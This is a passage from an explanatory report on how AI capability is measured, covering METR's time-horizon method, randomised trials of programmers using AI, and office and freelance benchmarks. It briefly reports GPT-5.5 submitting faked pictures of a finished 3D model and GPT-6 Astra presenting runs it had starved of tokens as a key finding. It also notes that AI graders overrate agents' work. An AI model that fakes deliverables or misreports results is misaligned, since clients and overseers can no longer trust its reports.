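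With so few long tasks, small decisions in the analysis have large effects on a model's estimated horizon. METR (2026) tested several of these decisions on Opus 4.6. When it left out the public tasks, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects that the model is good at that kind of work. METR also changed all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. This raised the model's success rate but lowered its horizon to 9 hours, because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

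The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models, perhaps by about 30%. But METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

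The rate of growth is much more certain than any one model's horizon. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by half, every model's horizon would be too long by half, but the doubling time of horizons would be the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who work faster. The long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest, and the growth would look slower than it was.

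Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question METR's assumption that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. When they let the data determine the relationship, they found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, METR's assumption held fairly well. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Lewis made a similar complaint about Epoch AI's index. Nguyen and Fithian's correction reduces the estimated progress of early models such as GPT-4, whose horizon was 4 minutes, and leaves more recent gains largely intact. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

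### What a horizon of eight hours does not mean

The time horizon measures task difficulty, expressed in human time. Many people misread it as how long a model can work on its own, but models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would, and a model can run for days without achieving anything. Repeating an easy job doesn't make it a long task either. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

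Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR's researcher reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. The researcher puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, models sometimes don't do worse on longer tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. The researcher cannot explain this.

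The instructions for each METR task contain everything a person needs, and a program can check whether the task was completed. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations, knowledge of an existing system and cooperation with other people. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time. The researcher doubts that a horizon of several months would have a clear meaning, because hardly anyone works for months without talking to colleagues, and none of METR's tasks include such conversations.

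A company can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than the horizon. If mistakes are serious and hard to spot, a model may need to succeed 98% of the time to be worth using. METR can't measure reliability that high. The researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, and far fewer than 1% of them could have faulty tests. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro suggest that this standard would be hard to meet.

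Commentators have often ignored these limits. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people who share METR's chart tend to suggest that models will soon replace a large share of office workers. METR has rejected that reading in its FAQ.

### Harder tasks and tasks without a right answer

METR published results from a new and harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The paper estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. METR's original estimate, based on models from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every six or seven months, or three- to fourfold growth in a year. On the coding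 and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The new horizons are shorter than the old ones implied. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, nine months of doubling every 3.6 months would have taken the best models to almost 70 hours. The most likely explanation is that results on the old tasks overstated what Opus 4.6 could do, as METR had warned they might. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, had guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result in March, she thought her forecast was much too low, but the 27 hours measured in November is close to it. This comparison is loose because the tasks changed, but it suggests that a single measurement with such a wide interval deserves little weight.

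Kinniment and colleagues also set tasks that no program could mark. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers judged the designs. Designing such a test means deciding what is worth measuring, foreseeing how a model might cheat and noticing when a result would be meaningless. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

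Even so, models are improving at this work. METR rated designs from the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can apparently come close to an acceptable standard and still not be worth using. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. There are no human times to fit a curve to, and a rating like "borderline" is much coarser than a pass rate over hundreds of attempts.

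Training probably explains part of the difference, since developers can most easily train models on work that a program can grade, such as proofs and code. Epoch AI warns that the faster progress it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's researcher makes the same point about METR's own tasks. Any task that a program can grade could also be used for training, so it is hard to build an automatic test that does not overstate what models can do.

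### Horizons inside AI companies

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart gives a badly misleading idea of what models can do at work. He relies on figures from OpenAI and Google about tasks their own employees gave to models. His comparisons imply that models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than such estimates predicted.

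The ratios are less reliable than they look because Naam estimated these models' horizons from Epoch AI's capability index rather than using horizons measured by METR. One estimate, 26.7 hours, is close to METR's measured 27 hours only by coincidence. METR's figure is also for 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees set may have been impossible. Impossible tasks can greatly reduce the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The model with an 8-hour horizon and b = 1 succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible for anyone, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it does only on tasks of 30 minutes or less. If 20% are impossible, it never reaches 80%. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its tests, but nobody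 does this for the requests that employees type during an ordinary day. Part of the gap may therefore come from impossible requests rather than from the models.

Still, a large gap almost certainly exists. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, and the maintainers' reviews also suggest a gap. METR's researchers largely agree with Naam about this, since they have long described their tasks as cleaner than real work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

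They disagree more about what the trend predicts. Naam expects messy work to keep progress well below forecasts based on METR's chart. But METR's data are also consistent with models improving on such work at a similar pace from a lower starting point, as models seem to have done in designing tests. Choosing between these views would require several years of measurements on the same kind of real work. People would also need to attempt the same tasks to identify the impossible ones.

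## Randomised trials of programmers working with AI

Randomised trials measure whether people get more done with a model, while benchmarks measure what the model can do. The results can differ. A model that fails a task on its own may still save a programmer hours of searching, and code that is usually correct may take longer to check than it saves. Similarly, good advice from a model did not clearly lead to healthier patients in the Kenyan clinics. Researchers running a trial decide at random who gets the tool, or for which tasks, because programmers given the choice would use AI on the jobs that suit it, and a comparison of working times would largely reflect that choice.

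### METR's first trial

METR, the group behind the time horizon, ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

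Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. They could use any AI tool on 136 of the 246 tasks, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 they could use no generative AI. The researchers measured the effect as:

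change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the researchers corrected for this. They also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes two hours without AI.

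| Source of the figure | Change in time | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1 h 13 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1 h 14 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1 h 31 min |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1 h 36 min |
| Measured result | +19% | 2 h 23 min |

The developers logged their own working times, so the same people recorded longer times with AI and then remembered being faster with it. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times.

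### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, using surveys, interviews and screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. The five likely causes were the developers' overoptimism about AI, their deep knowledge of the projects, the size and complexity of the code, the models' unreliability, and the models' lack of information about unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. This fits METR's separate review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on some of the same projects, in which no pull request was ready to merge.

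Only seven of the 16 developers (44%) had used Cursor before, so the slowdown might reflect inexperience with the tools. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those seven, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but they warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. Some developers also said that they had used AI more than they normally would because they were in a study. They were slowed down about as much as those who reported normal use, and the effect of this overuse on the overall result remains unclear. Cheating probably made little difference, since the researchers found only three cases in 54 recordings.

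The finding therefore applies to experts working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues thought AI might help a great deal on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help even the developers they had studied.

### The follow-up

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when many programmers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

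| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. METR thinks AI probably made these developers faster by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much. The evidence is weak mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join or to continue, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

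Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 50 minutes each. The ten tasks take 1,000 minutes without AI and 800 with it, a reduction of 20%. Now suppose the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps from the trial. The remaining seven take 700 minutes without AI and 650 with it, a reduction of about 7%. Randomly assigning each submitted task to be done with or without AI gives a fair estimate for those seven, but it can't correct for the three left out.

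Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had submitted when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers tend to give up on the longest of these tasks, the ones they finish will be unusually short, and AI will look less helpful than it is.

METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers even less willing to work without AI. Someone who dislikes working without AI might accept it for $150 but not for $50, so the lower rate would tend to drive away the people who valued AI most. METR believes that programmers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but it changed both the pay and the study period, so it cannot separate their effects.

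Agents also made working time hard to define. Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its code, and works on something else during the 45 minutes the agent takes to write it. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, logging 60 minutes implies that AI saved no time, and logging 15 implies that it saved 75%. Some participants worked this way and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

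An outside reanalysis supports METR's suspicion that the missing tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI reduced time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD got a reduction of about 20% by assuming that half the work was missing and that AI would have helped more with it. TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large effect, so the 20% figure illustrates how much selection could matter and is not a best estimate.

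### How people misquote the two trials

The follow-up's estimate that AI reduced task time by 18% comes from ten people, and its interval includes zero. METR warned against relying on it. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, set out to correct enthusiasts' claim that it proved an 18% productivity boost. An 18% reduction in time is also different from an 18% boost in productivity, because someone who needs 18% less time for each task can do about 22% more tasks in an hour. METR's own phrase, "a speedup of -18%", adds to the confusion, because a reader could easily take the minus sign to mean that the developers slowed down.

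Bowley then overstates the problem by writing that developers "won't work without" AI. METR judged that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, and 57 people agreed to do some of their work without AI.

Sceptics more often leave out the date of the result. In July 2026 the Chinese news site Sina ran an article headlined "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%" (*AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%*). Its summary identifies METR and the experienced open-source developers, but the headline presents a result from early 2025 as a general fact about AI. The figure is also slightly wrong, because developers who take 19% longer do about 16% less per hour.

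*Agentic Much?* (2026), a paper on the spread of coding agents, incorrectly reports that developers in the first trial spent 9% of their time waiting for AI. They spent 4% waiting and 9% reviewing or cleaning up its output. The difference matters because a faster model would reduce the waiting, but only a more reliable one would reduce the cleaning up.

The original trial supports the claim that AI slowed down experienced maintainers of large projects in early 2025. The follow-up supports only the weaker claim that, in late 2025, developers still willing to do some tasks without AI were probably a little faster with it. Neither trial measured the effect of the models available at the end of 2026.

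### New designs and their first results

METR proposed six other ways to study the question. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise for the same number of participants. METR also plans to keep building tests of what agents can do alone. It has published results from the other three, which are fixed tasks, records of ordinary use and questionnaires.

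In a fixed-task experiment, the researchers choose the work, so participants cannot withhold tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, the design avoids the refusals that spoiled the follow-up, but it cannot show how much either model helps compared with none. The pilot also covers only one task with an easily measured result, the kind of work at which models do best.

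For the second approach, METR analysed 5,305 records of its technical staff using Claude Code. METR (2026) estimated that in January 2026 the tool sped up the tasks it helped with by a factor of 1.5 to 13 for seven employees. The researcher who did the analysis considers this a rough upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. People give an agent the tasks it does well, and some of those tasks would not otherwise have been worth doing.

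METR (2026) tried to allow for this by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the value of their work as well as its speed. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

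Participants in the first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust even the lower figures. The survey's self-reports therefore cannot refute the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could examine the published work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier finding, reported smaller gains than any other group.

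Survey answers can also change greatly from year to year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Models improved during that year, so the fall probably reflects changes in expectations, in how people used the tools or in who answered, rather than a loss of capability.

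### Other trials and company data

Trials by other researchers have mostly found that AI helps, but they tested older tools. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the two best known, both of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. In one, developers using Copilot wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster. The task was small and standard, and Becker and colleagues suspect that the model had seen many similar programs in training. The other trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found a 26% increase in completed tasks. Junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. METR's first trial studied only senior developers of this kind, so its result conflicts with the 26% increase less than the headline figures suggest.

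The 26% figure also comes from counting finished work, whereas METR timed tasks that developers had defined in advance. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity if programmers start splitting the same job into smaller pieces. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, although a typical study used only five. It concludes that the assistants can help but that the evidence does not support a simple answer that holds in every setting.

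*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared separate groups of people and found that those with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less well. The agents gave them no advantage in accuracy when they later had to extend the code. Participants still preferred working with agents, so their preference was a poor guide to how well they understood their own programs.

Inside a company, someone also has to review the extra code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times, comparing changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at those that had not yet. Programmers' productivity rose, but the firms' software output rose by less. After firms introduced agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. This is weaker evidence than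 a randomised trial, because firms that adopt early may differ in other ways, but it covers far more people and ordinary working conditions.

Counts of code can therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive. That would still be a very large gain, but nobody has checked the estimate by randomly taking the agents away.

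## Paid office and freelance work

Few office tasks have an answer that a program can check. A price quotation or an apartment design succeeds if the person who ordered it accepts it, so people have to judge the work. Three tests that rely on human judgment gave results that seem hard to reconcile. In February 2026, the best score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, was 74%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, was only 4%, as Brand and Burnham report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). The same month, Epoch AI published *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), in which its researcher Anson Ho wrote that he had given AI agents three tasks from his own job and would not have used any of the results.

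### Where the tasks come from and who judges them

OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation from a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take professionals seven hours on average. Specialists compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

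The Remote Labor Index (RLI) mostly uses work that people had already done for clients. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The final set has 240 projects, many of them involving images, video, sound or 3D models. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. One of the longest, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work passes.

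In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Freelancers sold finished projects | Staff chose them from their regular work |
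| Context supplied | A prompt and any reference files | The brief and input files | About what a new employee gets, with a workspace and a Google account |
| Grader | Specialists in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts | Epoch AI, by hand, with a rubric |
| Success | The grader prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | A reasonable client would accept the work as the commissioned job | The work meets everything Epoch AI expects of an employee |

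These standards differ in strictness. A specialist may prefer the model's report to the professional's without thinking either is fit to send. RLI sets a firmer minimum because its evaluators compare the agent's work with a version that a professional completed for the job. But they also require the agent's work to be at least as good as that version, even though a real client might accept a slightly worse logo at a tenth of the price.

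Mazeika and colleagues report that RLI's evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is not very reassuring, because the agents failed at nearly everything, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. A more useful figure would be how often a second evaluator also accepted work that the first had accepted.

### GDPval's first and later results

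Professionals won most of the early comparisons on GDPval. GPT-4o matched or beat them 12.4% of the time and GPT-5 38.8%, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached 70.9%, and its Pro version 74.1%. These scores include ties. Specialists preferred GPT-5.2's work in 50% of comparisons, called 21% a tie and preferred the professional's work in 29%.

Claude Opus 4.6 may have done better still. It clearly outperformed GPT-5.2 in Artificial Analysis's version of the test, but in that version Gemini 3 Pro judges the models' work only against other models' work, so the result can't show how often Opus 4.6 would have beaten a professional.

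Towards AI wrote that GPT-5.2 had taken AI from a "skilled intern" to a "senior manager" on many knowledge tasks. GDPval can't support the comparison to a senior manager, because a senior manager has to decide what work needs doing, and in GDPval the prompt specifies the work. The information needed to complete each task is also either provided or available through a web search. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

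Ho is sceptical for a different reason. He points out that models had caught up with professionals on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remained muted, and concludes that the test is a poor early indicator of automation. But he was writing only two months after GPT-5.2 came out, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it, so the muted effect was weak evidence about the model's abilities.

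### From six freelance projects to 35

When CAIS and Scale AI released RLI in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By Scale AI's count, it earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that the freelancers had charged, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

Scale AI also examined hundreds of failed submissions. It found that 45.6% were not of professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as a video that stopped early. One agent was supposed to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. It ignored the picture and submitted two new rings that did not match each other. The successes were mostly things an agent could make from scratch, such as sound effects, logos and reports.

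Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI systems were "far from capable" of doing the varied work of remote freelancers on their own. The testers' poor harnesses gave some reason to doubt this, but they were not the main reason for the low scores. According to Brand and Burnham, models in these harnesses had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. One harness ran on Linux, which can't run Photoshop, so the models had to use weaker substitutes. CAIS and Scale AI later installed more software and allowed much more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4% of the projects.

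The large increase came in July 2026, when CAIS announced "A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation" in a post linked by Import AI (2026). The figures below come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, and the counts are calculated from the rates.

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
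| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 10 of 240 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 with a critic | 35 of 218 | 16.1% |

Fable 5 was a stronger model, but it also had a better harness, in which a second agent, the critic, played a demanding client. The critic opened the files, took screenshots, compared the work with the brief and sent it back for changes until it found nothing more to criticise or the budget ran out. CAIS thinks the critic turned extra spending into better work. Agents had up to 24 hours. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50, which CAIS allowed because Fable 5's tokens cost more.

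With the $50 limit, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The best rate would therefore have doubled since February even without Fable 5 and its larger budget. CAIS would have to run an older model, such as Opus 4.6, in the new harness to find out how much of that doubling came from the critic.

American export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 before the model had attempted the last 22 projects. Even if it had failed all of them, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the others. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so the July figure no longer measures the best models.

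An automation rate doesn't include the cost of failed attempts. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every attempt, each successful project would have cost about $930, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers' work. The true cost was probably lower, because $150 was the limit rather than the typical amount spent. But someone would also have had to review about six deliverables to find each one worth keeping.

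The July results also differ from METR's findings on software, because the models' success rate on RLI did not fall on jobs that took freelancers longer. A long animation job may involve many fiddly steps that a person has to do by hand, while a short one may depend on a single visual judgement that a model gets wrong. A design agency therefore can't use an eight-hour horizon in software to work out which of its own eight-hour jobs a model can do.

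### AI graders

People need time and suitable software to judge 240 projects, so CAIS tested whether AI models could do the grading. It calibrated the AI graders on work by older models and then used them to grade newer ones. They gave Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times the rate that human evaluators did, and GPT-5.5 nearly three times. That would have raised GPT-5.5's rate from 6.3% to about 18%, which is higher than the rate human evaluators gave Fable 5. The AI graders put the models in roughly the right order, so they were more useful for ranking agents than for estimating how much work an agent could do.

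Judging such work takes many of the skills needed to do it. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of the finished object. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape, and current agents are weak at using 3D modelling software.

The critic in the harness may have made the graders' task harder. It had already sent back work with faults it detected, so the remaining faults were more likely to be ones that AI systems miss. A grader based on a similar model would tend to miss them too. Using the same kind of AI to improve the work and to grade it could therefore raise the scores faster than the quality.

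Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found another bias in Epoch AI's tests, where models preferred their own output to better work by people. AI grading is easier to defend when the rubric consists of facts. APEX-Agents, a test of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, uses a language model to check factual rubric items, and Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable. They would presumably worry more about a model judging whether an advertisement looked professional.

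### Why work that meets 65% of a rubric is rejected

In Epoch AI's October test, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye write in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented those runs as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like this can earn marks for its code, charts and clear writing even though its main conclusion is false. Human researchers make such mistakes too, as Apple's did when they counted unsolvable river-crossing puzzles as failures by the models. But an employer who wants to hand over the work needs someone to catch the error,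 which in this case would mean examining the experiment closely.

A rubric score is an average, whereas a client needs all the essential criteria met in the same piece of work. Suppose a job has ten required criteria and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The model's average rubric score is 95%, but the client has to send back four out of ten pieces. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates.

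| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In practice, failures are not independent. A model that misreads the brief may fail several criteria at once, so more of its other work is free of faults. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time, 95% of its work is acceptable when all its failures occur in the same pieces, but only 50% is when no piece has more than one failure. The 60% figure is therefore near the bottom of the possible range, but a client can't tell from an average score alone where in that range a model falls.

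The company Rox found a gap of about this size when it gave 49 models 36 sales tasks. Most of the leading models scored between 85% and 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). A model with an independent 88% chance of meeting each criterion would fully complete about 30% of tasks with nine or ten criteria. A company that read only the averages would greatly underestimate how much checking it needed to do.

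Hong and colleagues suggest that models scoring 65% may have met the easier items, so the score does not mean that they are about two thirds of the way to doing the job. The models could propose promising directions for research, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could run. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a cluttered chart with too much information, while Epoch AI's own designer made a simple one.

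### The November test

Epoch AI published another round of results on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

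OpenAI had introduced GPT-6.2 that month in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, under the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch AI's results don't refute this claim for every profession, but they are a good reason to ask which outputs and whose standards OpenAI meant.

The 17-point gap is evidence that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ in how well they do a particular organisation's work, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If the November round had 11 tasks, as in October, and each model's scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, each average would have a standard error of about 6 points. If the two models' scores were also unrelated, the gap would have a standard error of about 8.5 points, so a 17-point gap would be on the edge of statistical significance. Eleven tasks from one research group would also be a small sample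 of office work.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks also helps explain the absence of any success. It had dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, they will keep finding that models fail the whole test, however much of the organisation's work has moved to AI. Counting the dropped tasks would measure progress better than scoring the remaining ones.

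### When people supply context and correct drafts

All three tests may understate what AI can do for a business, because the model has to finish the work alone from one set of instructions. People seldom work that way. Freelancers ask clients questions, and employees show drafts to colleagues. Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments on his own articles. Employees who had one attempt and no feedback might not meet all of Epoch AI's rubric either. In METR's review, software maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written fixes.

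Even a model that usually fails can save time if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a freelancer lets a model try each project first, checks the result, and does the job by hand if it isn't good enough. Let T be the time the job takes by hand, c the time needed to check the model's work and p the chance that it is acceptable. The average time per job is then:

c + (1 − p)T

This is less than T whenever c is less than pT. With p at Fable 5's 16.1% and T at RLI's median of 11.5 hours, pT is about 1 hour 50 minutes. A freelancer who could judge the result in half an hour would save about an hour and 20 minutes per project on average, and more if parts of the rejected work were usable. However, running the model can cost up to $150, which is most of the $200 that the median client paid.

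People who use the models every day often rate them more highly than these tests do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. As a demonstration, he asked it to make the most impressive thing it could for his newsletter's readers, and without further guidance it produced a video that he considered expert work. However, that request let the model choose the subject and style, which a client's brief usually specifies. On RLI, too, the agents did best when they could create something from scratch.

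How much correction helps depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes. Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey data he supplied, and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links but introduced new problems, and the text still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again. Supervision worked better in the later trials with law students. Opus 4.5 is also a year old, and the newest models may make better use of comments. The case that the tests understate AI is therefore strong for work where an expert can quickly spot the errors, but weak for work like Ho's article, where finding them takes about as long as writing.

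### What a self-contained task leaves out

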